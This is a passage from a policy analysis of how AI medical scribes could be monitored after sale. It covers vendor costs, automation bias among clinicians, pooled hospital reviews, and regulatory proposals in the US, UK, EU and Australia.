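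Neither article yet binds the makers of scribes that qualify as medical devices. The Act came into force in August 2024, but as adopted, its high-risk rules apply to products such as medical devices only from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

### Privacy, cost and control of the data

Australian vendors welcomed the TGA's review and asked for clearer guidelines, according to *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*. But a vendor could make three objections to the duties described here.

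Surveillance requires only a sample of recordings, though a vendor may object that privacy rules prevent it from keeping recordings at all. Deleting audio quickly protects patients, and some scribes never store it. In the earlier example, the vendor needs about one consultation in 400, so it could choose these at random, ask for any consent the law requires and delete the rest as usual. Patients who refuse may differ from those who agree, which would make the sample less representative. EU data-protection law also allows the use of health data to ensure the quality and safety of health care and medical devices, if legislation provides suitable safeguards.

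Fox and colleagues' method sends the full transcript and note to two AI companies, so a hospital would need data-processing agreements with both. Removing patients' identities from the sample helps, but Fox and colleagues advise replacing names consistently in the transcript and the note, because blanking them out would hide cases in which the scribe had invented a name. For tests of the software alone, the vendor can avoid using patient data by running mock consultations with actors, as their study did.

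Cost is a stronger objection for small vendors than for large ones. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on AI models to check 565 notes, or roughly 94 cents each. At that price, a quarterly sample of 3,820 notes would cost about $3,600. But automated review misses many omissions, so the vendor would also need human reviewers. Reviewing the sample by hand would take about 320 hours, or $32,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. That is about two cents a note for a vendor with 1.5 million notes a quarter, but more than two dollars a note for a start-up with 15,000. Device law's allowance for proportionate surveillance would reduce the start-up's bill, but the start-up couldn't detect the change with a much smaller sample.

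Customers do control some of the data that surveillance requires. A vendor already has the number of notes, the software version and usually the draft, so it has no good excuse for failing to link them. But the hospital may have the only record of whether the clinician corrected the draft or whether a missing allergy later hurt the patient. The vendor can ask for that information in its contracts, and the AI Act will eventually require hospitals to monitor high-risk systems and report certain problems to the provider. However, a manufacturer's duty to collect data does not give it a right to search a hospital's records.

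## What hospital monitoring can see and where it falls short

The sixth premise is that hospital monitoring supplies information that adverse-event reports miss. Hospitals hold records that a vendor cannot search, but they need more than access to detect a decline in performance. Someone has to review enough notes, compare them with good evidence of what people said, and pass the result to a company or regulator that can act on it.

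### What hospitals do now

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2024 survey of US hospitals. Of the 1,587 that used predictive AI, which estimates, for example, a patient's risk of readmission, 79 per cent evaluated or monitored it after introducing it, but only 58 per cent did so for all or most of their models. At another 18 per cent, the respondent, typically the chief information officer, did not know. Two-thirds had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating these tools.

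These figures probably overstate how closely hospitals monitor their scribes. Only about half of the invited hospitals responded, and "evaluation or monitoring" could mean a single review or weekly ones. The survey also covered predictive tools, whose output can eventually be checked against the patient's record in a way that a scribe's note cannot. An earlier survey, described in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, found that 61 per cent of hospitals using predictive models had checked their accuracy on the hospital's own data. Hospitals that used the models to predict inpatient risk were more likely to check than those that used them for billing. The researchers suspected that staff wrongly considered administrative tools less risky, and vendors usually sell scribes as administrative tools.

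UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026), a newer but much smaller survey of just over two dozen health-system leaders, does cover documentation, their most common use of AI. It found that 92 per cent tested other companies' AI tools before deploying them, though the tests ranged from formal protocols to informal trials. The leaders did not agree on how to measure success, and the published findings give no figure for checks after deployment. Trials before purchase can also be too short. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, some clinicians whose hospitals had tried several scribes said the decision came before they could assess them fully.

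After a hospital introduces a scribe, the easiest things to measure are time and satisfaction. Shah and colleagues cite a programme that followed 20 clinicians through 8,527 visits and recorded their documentation time and burnout, but not the accuracy of the notes. They also cite a randomised trial of two scribes with 238 physicians, which reported occasional inaccuracies but did not measure them systematically. Time and satisfaction show whether clinicians benefit from the scribe, but both can improve while the notes get worse, because a doctor who stops checking drafts will finish earlier and may well be happier.

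Many scribes also have a feedback button. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, sent through a scribe made by Abridge. Over 16 months, 470 physicians used the scribe for 50,123 visits and left 467 comments, fewer than one per 100 visits. One physician wrote 151 of them, and 415 physicians wrote none.

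The comments revealed real problems. Of the 390 that remained after the researchers removed groups unrelated to safety, 72 concerned wrong drug names, doses or instructions. Another 67 concerned sleep medicine, but one sleep specialist seems to have written many of those, so they do not show that the scribe was worse in sleep clinics. The number of comments also does not measure how often the scribe made errors. If 2 per cent of the notes had contained a serious error, there would have been about 1,000 such notes, compared with 390 comments about problems of any severity. Dai and colleagues warn that physicians may correct errors without reporting them, so a lack of comments does not show that the notes were safe.

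### The case for checking locally

The strongest argument for hospital monitoring is that hospitals have evidence nobody else has. In the earlier penicillin example, the hospital held the March note, the October prescription and the record of the emergency treatment. The vendor had at most the recording and the draft, and the regulator had nothing until someone sent a report. A hospital could search for such cases by listing every patient treated for a serious drug reaction and checking whether an AI-written note had left out a known allergy.

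Other staff independently record much of the information in the scribe's notes. A nurse asks about allergies on admission, and a pharmacist compiles a list of medicines. If the scribe's notes disagreed with the pharmacist's lists for 4 per cent of patients in spring and 8 per cent in autumn, the hospital would have a good reason to investigate, even without any recordings. The comparison would not show which document was right, but reviewers would know which records to check.

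A hospital can also find faults that arise from its own rooms, staff and patients. If new microphones in one clinic cause errors, those errors will hardly affect the vendor's average error rate across hundreds of customers. Hospital staff can go to the clinic, check the equipment and turn the scribe off that afternoon. They can do this even if the scribe is not legally a medical device, as many are not.

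Local clinicians are also better placed to judge which errors matter. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-written drafts that found six omissions and one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the cases with omissions, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item, which suggests that much of the missing information was unimportant. A reviewer using only a checklist would have counted all six omissions as failures.

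Some checks don't need a dedicated team. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before looking at the AI draft, then compare the two. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would do this once a day, or about 20 times a month. Using the same definition of a serious error, 190 doctors would compare 3,800 notes in a month, about the number needed to detect a rise in the error rate from 2 to 3 per cent. The method needs no recording, and it makes doctors recall the visit before the draft can influence them. It would miss anything that both the doctor and the scribe left out, and it uses up a little of the time the scribe saves.

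Some hospitals can do considerably more. At UCSF, an AI operations team worked with Zhou and colleagues on their method for detecting changes in drafts and edits. The team preferred the version that described each change in words, because they could act on it. But this was a research project at a large university hospital.

### What one thorough programme caught

The Hyperscribe study, published in April 2026, shows how much more a programme can find by combining several kinds of monitoring. Shah and colleagues tested each new version of Hyperscribe on 823 cases, 736 of them from real visits, and also collected comments and technical records. Canvas Medical, the vendor, ran and funded the programme, so it is evidence of what monitoring can achieve rather than what hospitals now do.

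| Source of information | What it revealed | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Tests against clinicians' scoring criteria | Four versions with different instructions and structure scored about the same; newer language models brought a large improvement | 919 hours of clinicians' time, then about $3,600 of computing per version |
| Comments from users | 42 of 107 concerned missing or inadequate entries in the chart, 22 the controls and workflow, and 8 confusion between speakers | Staff to investigate the comments and trace faults |
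| Technical records | 6.6% of attempts to produce a note in the tests met an error, but automatic retries raised completion to 99.6% | Logs of requests to the language model and its responses |

Most of the human effort went into the scoring criteria. Two clinicians separately read each case, compared several notes and listed what a good note should contain. Their criteria counted as valid only if the note they considered best scored higher than the one they considered worst. Twenty clinicians spent five months on this, including training. At $100 an hour, their 919 hours would cost about $92,000, on top of roughly $25,000 for computing.

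Each source revealed problems that the others missed. Tests on stored cases could not show that users had to resume a paused recording before they could stop it. Comments could not establish whether one version was better than another, because different users had different patients. The technical records showed whether the software had produced a note, but not whether the note was accurate. Some complaints needed long investigation. One example was information from one patient getting into another's record, which is one of the most dangerous faults a scribe can have, and its cause was still unclear.

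Over three months, the share of comments reporting errors fell from 79 to 30 per cent, while the share that were positive rose from 14 to 45 per cent. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that their repairs worked. The change is encouraging, but these figures are shares of a small number of comments from early users, not error rates. The same change could occur if dissatisfied users stopped commenting.

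A hospital would find this programme hard to copy. It could pay clinicians to write scoring criteria, but 919 hours is about half a year's work for one full-time employee. It would also need to test new versions before its doctors used them and see the output of each stage of the software, both of which Canvas Medical could do because it built the product.

### Clinicians who trust the draft

Hospitals rely most on the clinician who reads and signs each note, and this check can be very effective. The review *For the record* cites evidence that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. In the emergency-department study, five of the six physicians removed the invented splint and dressing, and the least experienced left them in.

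However, people tend to accept an automated answer even when they have evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. The experiment shows that expertise only partly protects against automation bias, but its figures do not predict error rates in practice because the system was simulated and wrong unusually often.

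The same thing seems to happen with text. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports a trial on 100 hospital admissions in which AI drafted the summary of each patient's stay. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of physician-written ones, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. A hospital that measured only editing would have concluded the AI summaries were better.

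In an experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians also missed most of the errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which 20 primary-care physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts with no edits. Medical Economics reported that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Three-quarters of the physicians nevertheless considered the drafts safe.

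Clinicians also say that they don't check everything. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom regularly used generative AI for documentation, mostly ChatGPT. On average, these users said they checked 70 per cent of the AI's outputs line by line, and those who trusted it more tended to check less. Thirty-six had found an error that could have affected a patient. ChatGPT is not a scribe, which limits the comparison. People may also exaggerate how carefully they work, so the true share checked could be lower.

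Better scribes may make this problem worse. In the pilot that Taylor and colleagues studied, 94.7 per cent of notes had no serious error and doctors signed nearly 15 per cent without edits, according to a commentary in Medical Economics (2026). An unedited note may have needed no changes. But with serious errors in 5.3 per cent of notes, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would meet about one a day. If only 1 per cent of drafts had a serious error, the same doctor would meet about one a week, in about 100 notes. Staying alert for an error that rare is presumably harder, though the experiments described here measured trust and not tiredness.

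Automation bias also affects the use of image-reading devices, but a radiologist who doubts the software can look at the scan again. A doctor who doubts a note usually has to rely on memory. Signing also produces very little information for surveillance. Doctors who catch an error in time to keep the patient safe often correct it without telling anyone else, and they can't report the errors they miss.

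### Too few notes and no recording

Someone other than the signing clinician therefore has to review a sample, and hospitals review only a small fraction of the notes they produce. Even in Taylor's pilot, which was designed to assess quality, physicians evaluated 356 of 7,545 notes, or 4.7 per cent. One large US medical group produced more than 2.5 million AI-written notes in a year, according to *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*. Reviewing 4.7 per cent of those at five minutes each would take nearly 10,000 hours.

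Such a large organisation could manage with a much smaller share, but a smaller hospital would find it harder to detect a rise in errors. If it reviews 100 notes a month and 2 per cent normally contain a serious error, it expects to find two such notes. A rise to 3 per cent adds only one more a month, which could easily be chance.

Reviewers also need something to compare the note with. A transcript does not reveal words the software misheard. With only the note, reviewers can find contradictions, such as "takes no medicines" and "continue warfarin", but they cannot tell a plausible invention from an accurate sentence.

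*Regulating the drafting fiction* observes that scribe products differ in their default settings for keeping data. Even if a product deletes recordings quickly, a hospital, like a vendor, can still do routine sampling by keeping just the recordings it chooses to review. But quick deletion can prevent a hospital from investigating harm, because the harm may appear long after the visit. The penicillin reaction came seven months later, and nobody could have known in March that this recording would matter. The hospital would have had to keep every recording for at least seven months, storing thousands of private conversations in case one was needed.

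This problem is largely new. A surgeon who removes a broken hip implant can send it to the manufacturer for examination. The equivalent evidence for an AI scribe is a recording, which the hospital or vendor may have deleted deliberately and with good reason.

### Unannounced changes and nothing to compare with

A hospital that detects more errors will want to know whether the software has changed. Zhou and colleagues write that scribe updates "are often unannounced" and that vendors give limited information about how the updates affect drafts and editing. Hospitals face a similar problem with the software in infusion pumps and patient monitors, but not with hip implants, which stay the same after surgery.

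Missing update dates also make a rise in errors harder to detect. If an update halfway through April raises the serious-error rate from 2 to 3 per cent, April's average rate will be only 2.5 per cent, because half the month's notes came from the old version. A hospital comparing April with March would need about 13,800 notes per period to detect that rise, compared with 3,800 for a rise to 3 per cent. If the hospital knew the date, it could separate the notes by version.

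Even a precise result can be hard to interpret without results from other hospitals. If reviewers find serious errors in 4 per cent of notes, the scribe may be poor, the consulting rooms may be noisy, or the reviewers may be strict. Results from a second hospital that uses the same scribe and definitions would help to separate these explanations. Registries for physical devices exist partly to make such comparisons. An implant registry can count repeat operations, which hospitals already record. Hospitals that use scribes would first have to agree on what counts as a serious error.

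### Incident reports that stay where they are

Most hospitals have a system for staff to report mistakes and near misses. If a patient gets the wrong dose, staff could report it as a medication error without mentioning that an AI scribe wrote the note. England collects NHS incident reports nationally, but analysts cannot use them to identify a faulty scribe if the reports don't name it.

Few reports seem to reach the device regulator. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of a Health Service Journal investigation, the MHRA received only five reports about ambient voice technology in 12 months through Yellow Card, its reporting scheme for medicines and devices. They concerned incorrect information, files that failed to save and patients' consent. Experts had expected more reports, and told the journal that many providers did not know about the scheme or were too busy to use it.

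England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which independently investigates patient-safety risks, is examining ambient voice technology. It announced the investigation on 6 August 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS*. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says adoption is accelerating but the safety implications are not fully understood. HSSIB also found signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are too immature to give confidence that anyone is identifying new risks.

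The investigators will look at how AI scribes have harmed or could harm patients in adult acute hospitals, and at who is accountable for their safety. They expect to publish in summer 2027. They can follow a case through a hospital, which is not possible with a short incident report. But one investigation will not provide continuing surveillance, and this one does not focus on family doctors.

Monitoring of older hospital software has the same weakness. HSSIB investigated electronic prescribing systems and found that hospitals did not consistently share what they learned about safety and often relied on informal networks. Many NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, also lacked the resources or skills to assess the risks properly. Prescribing systems have been central to hospital care for years, so these problems may not disappear as staff get used to AI scribes.

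Confidentiality can also keep useful reports inside an organisation. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 allows hospitals to share analyses of incidents with patient safety organisations, which study errors, and protects those analyses from most use in court. Staff are more willing to admit mistakes when their words cannot be used against them, but the protection also limits who else can read them. The law makes an exception for sending material about FDA-regulated products to the FDA or the manufacturer. A plain AI scribe may not count as an FDA-regulated product, so a hospital might have to remove identifying details or obtain permission before sending them material about it. Any reporting duties the hospital has as a user facility still apply.

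A vendor's contract might also forbid customers to publish test results or screenshots, which would stop one hospital from warning another. The 21st Century Cures Act bars developers of certified health-records software from restricting customers' communications about their experience with it, including safety problems, but this rule doesn't apply to a vendor that sells a separate scribe without certification. Confidential incident reports and restrictive contracts affect physical devices too, but secrecy does more harm when the fault is a small rise in errors that no single hospital can detect.

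### Buyers with a stake and practices without staff

A hospital that monitors its own AI scribe is also judging its decision to buy it. Its managers may have promised savings, and its doctors may not want to give up a tool that saves them work. In the study of clinicians' online accounts, participants said discussions of competing scribes focused on price, quality, usability and compliance. They also said billing requirements and productivity incentives influenced how they organised and reviewed notes. A note that supports a higher bill can therefore look successful even if it leaves out something clinically important.

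Hospitals also have a stake in surgical robots and other expensive equipment, so this conflict of interest is not new. With scribes, however, the people who benefit most from the product are also expected to report its errors. They will not necessarily hide problems, and hospitals have strong reasons to avoid harm and lawsuits. But the conflict is a reason to have someone outside the project review a sample.

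Many organisations have nobody to do this monitoring. A survey by Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent US hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI, and that larger hospitals and those in a multi-hospital system were more likely to check its accuracy and bias. Doctors' practices, which the survey did not cover, usually have even fewer staff. If a practice of four doctors produces 1,600 notes a month, reviewing 100 of them would take about eight hours, or 25 hours if the reviewer listened to 15-minute recordings. With a sample of that size, the practice could detect only a very large increase in errors.

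The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the MHRA and published its recommendations in September 2026, examined this problem. Its *Summary minutes* for December 2025 record a discussion of providers' ability to monitor products after sale, their digital infrastructure and leadership, and how staff hear back about incidents they report. Health professionals described to the Commission difficulty capturing incidents and near misses and following performance over time, and too few resources for continuous oversight. AI companies told it that reports from clinicians would not be enough on their own. These are opinions, not measurements of capacity, but both groups saw a gap in monitoring despite their different interests.

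### Forty hospitals and one rubric

Hospitals could overcome much of the shortage of reviewed notes by combining their results. Suppose hospitals using the same version of the same scribe each review 100 randomly chosen notes a month, using a shared written rubric for serious errors, and the normal rate of these errors is 2 per cent. The last column gives the smallest increase in that rate that a comparison of one month with the next would detect about 80 per cent of the time.

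| Hospitals | Notes reviewed a month | Time to review 3,820 notes | Increase detectable from one month to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 38 months | From 2% to about 12% |
| 10 | 1,000 | About 4 months | From 2% to about 4% |
| 40 | 4,000 | Just under 1 month | From 2% to 3% |

To compare notes from before and after a change to an AI scribe, a single hospital would need 38 months of notes from each period. A scribe that the vendor updates every month would go through dozens of versions in that time, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of one change. Forty hospitals that pooled their notes could compare two consecutive months instead, and none of them would have to do more work than before.

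Differences between hospitals make the real advantage smaller. For example, the combined error rate can rise just because the mix of notes changes. If half the notes come from hospitals with a 1 per cent error rate and half from hospitals with 3 per cent, the combined rate is 2 per cent. If the second group later supplies three-quarters of the notes, the combined rate rises to 2.5 per cent, although no hospital's notes have got worse. Taking the same number of notes from each hospital every month, and comparing each hospital with its own earlier results, avoids this problem.

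Software versions are a bigger difficulty, because vendors may release an update to only some customers. Suppose ten of the forty hospitals receive a version that raises their error rate from 2 to 3 per cent. Pooling the data from all forty can hide this change, because the combined rate rises only to 2.25 per cent. Detecting that increase would take about 52,000 notes per period, or 13 months of reviewing. If the hospitals knew which of them had the new version, they could analyse those ten separately and would need about four months.

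Every hospital has to use the same rubric, and reviewers have to apply it in the same way. Suppose all forty hospitals used the AI reviewer that Fox and colleagues ran with both a strict and a lenient instruction. If five hospitals switched from the strict instruction to the lenient one, the combined share of notes with an upheld error would rise from 27.8 to 36.4 per cent, and the scribe would seem to have become much worse. Hospitals could guard against this by having every reviewer regularly score a shared set of notes.

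Hospitals would also have to be willing and legally able to share their results. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues expect separate data stores to limit monitoring across organisations, and mention privacy, technical and organisational obstacles. But hospitals would not need to exchange notes for the basic calculation. Each could send the number of notes it reviewed, the number with serious errors, the type of visit and the software version. Investigators would need the notes only after detecting a problem from these figures.

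Pooling cannot replace local checks, because an average across forty hospitals hides a problem at one of them. If faulty microphones raised one hospital's error rate from 2 to 10 per cent, the combined rate would rise only from 2 to 2.2 per cent. That hospital could detect such a large increase by itself by reviewing about 135 notes from before the fault and 135 from after, which would take roughly six weeks for each set. It would still need other hospitals' data to find a small decline that affects them all.

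## Proposed ways to adapt the regime

Device law does not require hospitals to pool their reviews or the vendor of a plain AI scribe to tell them which software version produced a note. Researchers, hospitals and official advisers have proposed several ways to fill these gaps. The table compares the proposals on the six premises, which concern coverage by device law, identifiable events, reporting, versions and denominators, correction, and hospital monitoring.

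| Proposal | What would change | Who would pay | Premises it would help to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider reports to the FDA | Manufacturers would report changes and group-wide problems as well as single events | Manufacturers | Identifiable events; versions |
| Retesting and shared monitoring | Health systems using the same device would pool results voluntarily | Health systems and manufacturers, in shares not yet settled | Denominators; hospital monitoring |
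| UK National Commission | Supervised first use, lifelong monitoring, version tracking and fines | Manufacturers, the NHS and the regulator | All except coverage, which depends on a later consultation |
| Notify-only class | Plain scribes would come under device law without full registration | Vendors, but not much | Coverage; reporting |
| Purchase contracts | Buyers would demand version notices, data and repairs | Buyers, through the price | Versions; correction; hospital monitoring |
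| Health-record certification | Record software would have to label its AI tools | Record companies, then their customers | Versions |

### Wider reports to the FDA

Babic and colleagues would keep MAUDE but also have manufacturers report to the FDA each quarter whether they had significantly updated their training data or the conditions of use had substantially changed. A scribe vendor might disclose a new language model or a move from family practice into emergency departments.

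The report would also cover stability, meaning whether a device gives similar results for similar patients. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers compare pairs of patients and search for inputs that disrupt the system. A scribe vendor could have two actors with different accents perform the same consultation, including a mention of an allergy. If the allergy appears in only one of the notes, the vendor has found a possible problem to investigate that neither note would have revealed alone.

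This would make some problems reportable before anyone is hurt. But a report that the model has changed does not show that the notes have got worse, and manufacturers can disclose only the changes they know about, as Babic and colleagues accept. Quarterly reports are also slow for software. A vendor that changed its model on 2 January could wait until April to report it. At 500,000 notes a month, the new model would have written about 1.5 million by then.

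Babic and colleagues also want an independent investigator to examine deaths and serious injuries before the manufacturer files a report. This would keep out reports like those of the two deaths unrelated to the glucose monitor, but it would delay the warnings the system exists to collect. The manufacturer could instead report immediately, and the investigator could correct the report later.

### The FDA's consultation

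In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its questions covered performance measures, data sources, what should trigger a response, and how people use the devices. The American Hospital Association asked the agency to widen its adverse-event categories to include problems particular to AI. It also wanted standards that would make vendors do more of the monitoring, because small and rural hospitals often lack the staff. That shortage is real, though such standards would also save hospitals money.

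Device companies answered that existing controls are enough. They already have to run a quality system, investigate complaints, report injuries and correct faults. The recall record gives this argument some support, since manufacturers may have found many of the recalled faults themselves. The argument does not apply to a plain AI scribe sold outside device law, because none of these controls covers it.

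In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to some decision-support software, but in April it refused to exempt radiology AI from review before sale. It has also asked how software outside device law affects patient safety. None of these steps requires anyone to measure an AI scribe's error rate.

### Retesting and shared monitoring

Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* proposes a voluntary scheme run mainly by health systems, manufacturers and technology companies, with the FDA setting broad goals. Paragon is a US think tank that favours markets and limited government, and its proposal lists delayed products and compliance costs among the dangers of regulation. The scheme would monitor only AI devices that carry a medium or high risk of harm and are "unpredictable", meaning that the same input can produce different outputs.

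Devices that adapt to new data would be retested periodically on the manufacturer's original test data. The interval between tests would lengthen as long as the device kept passing. Retesting would not require hospitals to see the program's code or manufacturers to see patients' records.

Paragon does not intend this half of the scheme for devices whose design makes them unpredictable, such as language models. A scribe would still benefit from retesting, but the lengthening intervals would suit it badly, because an update can introduce faults even after years of good results. Suppose the tests are six months apart and an update makes the scribe leave a medicine out of one note in 100. The fault would last three months on average before the next test, and a vendor producing 500,000 notes a month would produce 15,000 faulty notes in that time. The vendor would also need to retest after every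 known change.

Paragon proposes performance monitoring for language models. The hospital's record system would collect wrong outputs, safety events and signs of declining performance, including malfunctions that hurt nobody. Software would turn these into anonymous summaries, and a shared registry would compare the health systems that use the same device. The registry would alert the FDA, the manufacturer and the other members when it found a worrying trend.

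This proposal comes closer than wider FDA reports to supplying a denominator and a comparison between hospitals. It works less well for scribes because the record system holds the note but has no field that marks an omission, so somebody must still find the errors. Paragon's definition of unpredictability also fits scribes poorly, since a scribe that drops allergies from the same recordings every time is predictable but still dangerous. Paragon suggests that a supplier of health records could run the registry, although some of these companies sell scribes themselves.

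Paragon expects manufacturers to join because they fear lawsuits. US courts sometimes protect a manufacturer that properly warned the doctor who chose its device, and Paragon argues that this defence would fail where the doctor can't assess how a complex AI system works. This argument is less persuasive for an AI scribe, because the vendor can point out that the doctor read and signed the note. Paragon also hasn't settled how to fund the scheme, and its next steps include developing financial models and incentives to sustain it.

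### The UK National Commission

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare has proposed the most ambitious programme, publishing 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. A call for evidence the previous winter drew 761 responses, about two-thirds of them from individuals. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, 73 per cent of respondents disagreed that the present framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards.

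Opinion on surveillance was more uniform. The MHRA (2026) reports that between 61 and 68 per cent of each main group of respondents, including industry, found the present arrangements insufficient. British companies were therefore less content than the device companies that responded to the FDA, though the British industry group also included trade associations and the bodies that certify devices. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages are not estimates of what the public or the professions think.

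The Commission recommends staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would first be used under close supervision and would receive fuller authorisation if it performed well. According to HTN, suitable places to start would include health-care providers that can show they are ready for AI.

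For a scribe, the supervised stage could involve reviewing 1,600 notes, which would normally be enough to show that a serious-error rate of 2 per cent is below a limit of 3 per cent. But the best-prepared providers are likely to be large hospitals, and their results may not hold for a practice of four doctors. Monthly updates would also leave the scribe either in the supervised stage indefinitely or fully authorised on the basis of a version that nobody uses any more.

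Other recommendations address the gaps in reporting more directly. The MHRA should introduce ways to identify AI devices in use, "including appropriate version control" (quoted in Robinson, 2026, *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*). Manufacturers should have a process for reporting a decline in performance, and those that break the law could face fines. The Commission also wants to improve the Yellow Card scheme. Some health professionals who answered the call for evidence had not known that the scheme covers devices, and several respondents asked for a national system for AI incidents.

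The public could search the site for safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents. Unless the site also showed how much people used each product, they could not calculate incident rates, a limitation MAUDE shares.

The Commission divides responsibility among manufacturers, health-care providers, professionals and regulators. This is sensible for scribes, since the vendor controls the software and the hospital has the evidence of harm. But shared duties are easy to neglect unless each has a named owner. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which is the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed.

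On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) sets out the first steps:

- draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices;
- a consultation in 2027 on which AI products are devices and how to classify them;
- a full timetable for the recommendations by spring 2027.

The government has promised only to explore staged authorisation. It has also funded three more years of AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA and developers test regulatory methods on real products. The new phase focuses on post-market surveillance, but it is for AI medical devices, which seems to exclude an AI scribe that only summarises.

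Much of the programme would also leave out plain scribes, because version tracking, staged authorisation and lifelong monitoring would apply to AI-enabled medical devices, and since July 2026 the MHRA has said that plain scribes are not devices. For scribes, the consultation on definitions therefore matters more than the recommendations on monitoring. According to HTN, the Commission said that some software that makers now declare as Class I may need more oversight than self-registration. If a wider definition put plain scribes into Class I and the rules for that class stayed the same, their makers would have duties, but nobody outside would check the surveillance plan before sale.

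### A class that only has to notify

Australia could exempt basic AI scribes from registration, as it already does for some decision-support software. Suppliers would notify the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) of their products without registering them, and the TGA would oversee adverse events. Megan Prictor's comparison of Australia's options includes lighter regulation of this kind.

A notification would cost a supplier far less than the $100,000 that one person in the industry estimated for meeting the full requirements. The TGA would also learn who is selling what, which it learned only in part from its voluntary survey. If each supplier also had to file a yearly count of notes and a list of versions with their release dates, the TGA would have a denominator for calculating incident rates for every product.

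The class would also remove vendors' incentive to delete an AI scribe's diagnostic suggestions just to escape surveillance, because they would have to report incidents with or without those suggestions.

Reporting alone would still be a poor way to detect harm. If the new duty doubled the share of harms that people trace and report, the regulator in the earlier example would need about 33 years of reports on each side of a change instead of 65. The class is worth having because it would give the regulator a list of suppliers, the denominators and the power to order corrections. Australia's present exemption covers only products that are already devices, so the class would probably need new law there, which the TGA does not plan.

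### Contracts and certification

A large buyer can impose duties on vendors by contract, without a change in the law. Robinson reports that NHS England Midlands has agreed a deal with Heidi that will bring its scribe to 1,239 general practices and to more than 70,000 clinicians in 15 hospital and community trusts. A buyer of this size can refuse to sign unless the vendor agrees to provide version numbers, which a single practice has little hope of negotiating.

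The contract could require notice before each update, a version number in every note, access to transcripts for a random sample and help finding old notes after a fault. The Commission recommends that contracts set out each side's risk controls so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", as HTN quotes it. However, a strong vendor can also use a contract to pass the monitoring to a weak buyer.

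Contracts also bind only the parties that sign them, so a private clinic using the same AI scribe gains nothing from a hospital's contract. If the vendor hides a fault, the buyer can claim compensation or cancel, but other customers may never hear of it. Each hospital's contract could also define a serious error differently, unless a national body writes a standard clause.

In the United States, health-record certification could be used in a similar way. The federal office that certifies record software has required labels, often called model cards, for predictive decision-support tools supplied with that software, though in December 2025 it proposed dropping the requirement. Babic and colleagues compare these labels to nutrition labels on food and suggest that the FDA could adopt them for AI devices. A hospital could learn from a label that the vendor tested a scribe only on English-language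 visits, but not that the scribe got worse last month. Certification would be more useful if it required record software to store the scribe's version with each note, but it might not cover a vendor that sells a separate app.

### How Sentinel answers a safety question

Paragon wants its registry to build on the FDA's Sentinel Initiative, an active-surveillance system used mainly for medicines and vaccines. It works like this:

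1. Insurers and health systems keep their own records, and each copies the relevant data into a common format. A hospital admission for bleeding then has the same code everywhere.
2. FDA scientists define a question, including the product, a comparison product, the outcome and the patients to count.
3. A coordinating centre writes a program that answers the question and sends it to the participating organisations.
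4. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers and checks the result.
5. The organisations send back mainly counts and other summaries, and keep the patients' records.
6. The centre combines the summaries, and the FDA decides whether to investigate further, warn doctors or do nothing.

The blood thinner dabigatran shows what this adds to passive reports. After approving it in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. The agency used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, an older drug, and announced in 2012 that bleeding did not appear to be more common with dabigatran. Doctors had probably been more likely to report bleeding when the drug was new. But the comparison adjusted little for differences between the two groups of patients. A larger FDA study in 2014, of more than 134,000 older patients, did adjust for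 them and found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the stomach and gut. Monitoring therefore needs both a denominator and comparable groups.

Implant registries use a simpler method, counting repeat operations. Australia's joint registry reported in 2007 that one hip implant, the ASR, needed replacing unusually often. The manufacturer withdrew it worldwide in 2010.

### A Sentinel for scribes

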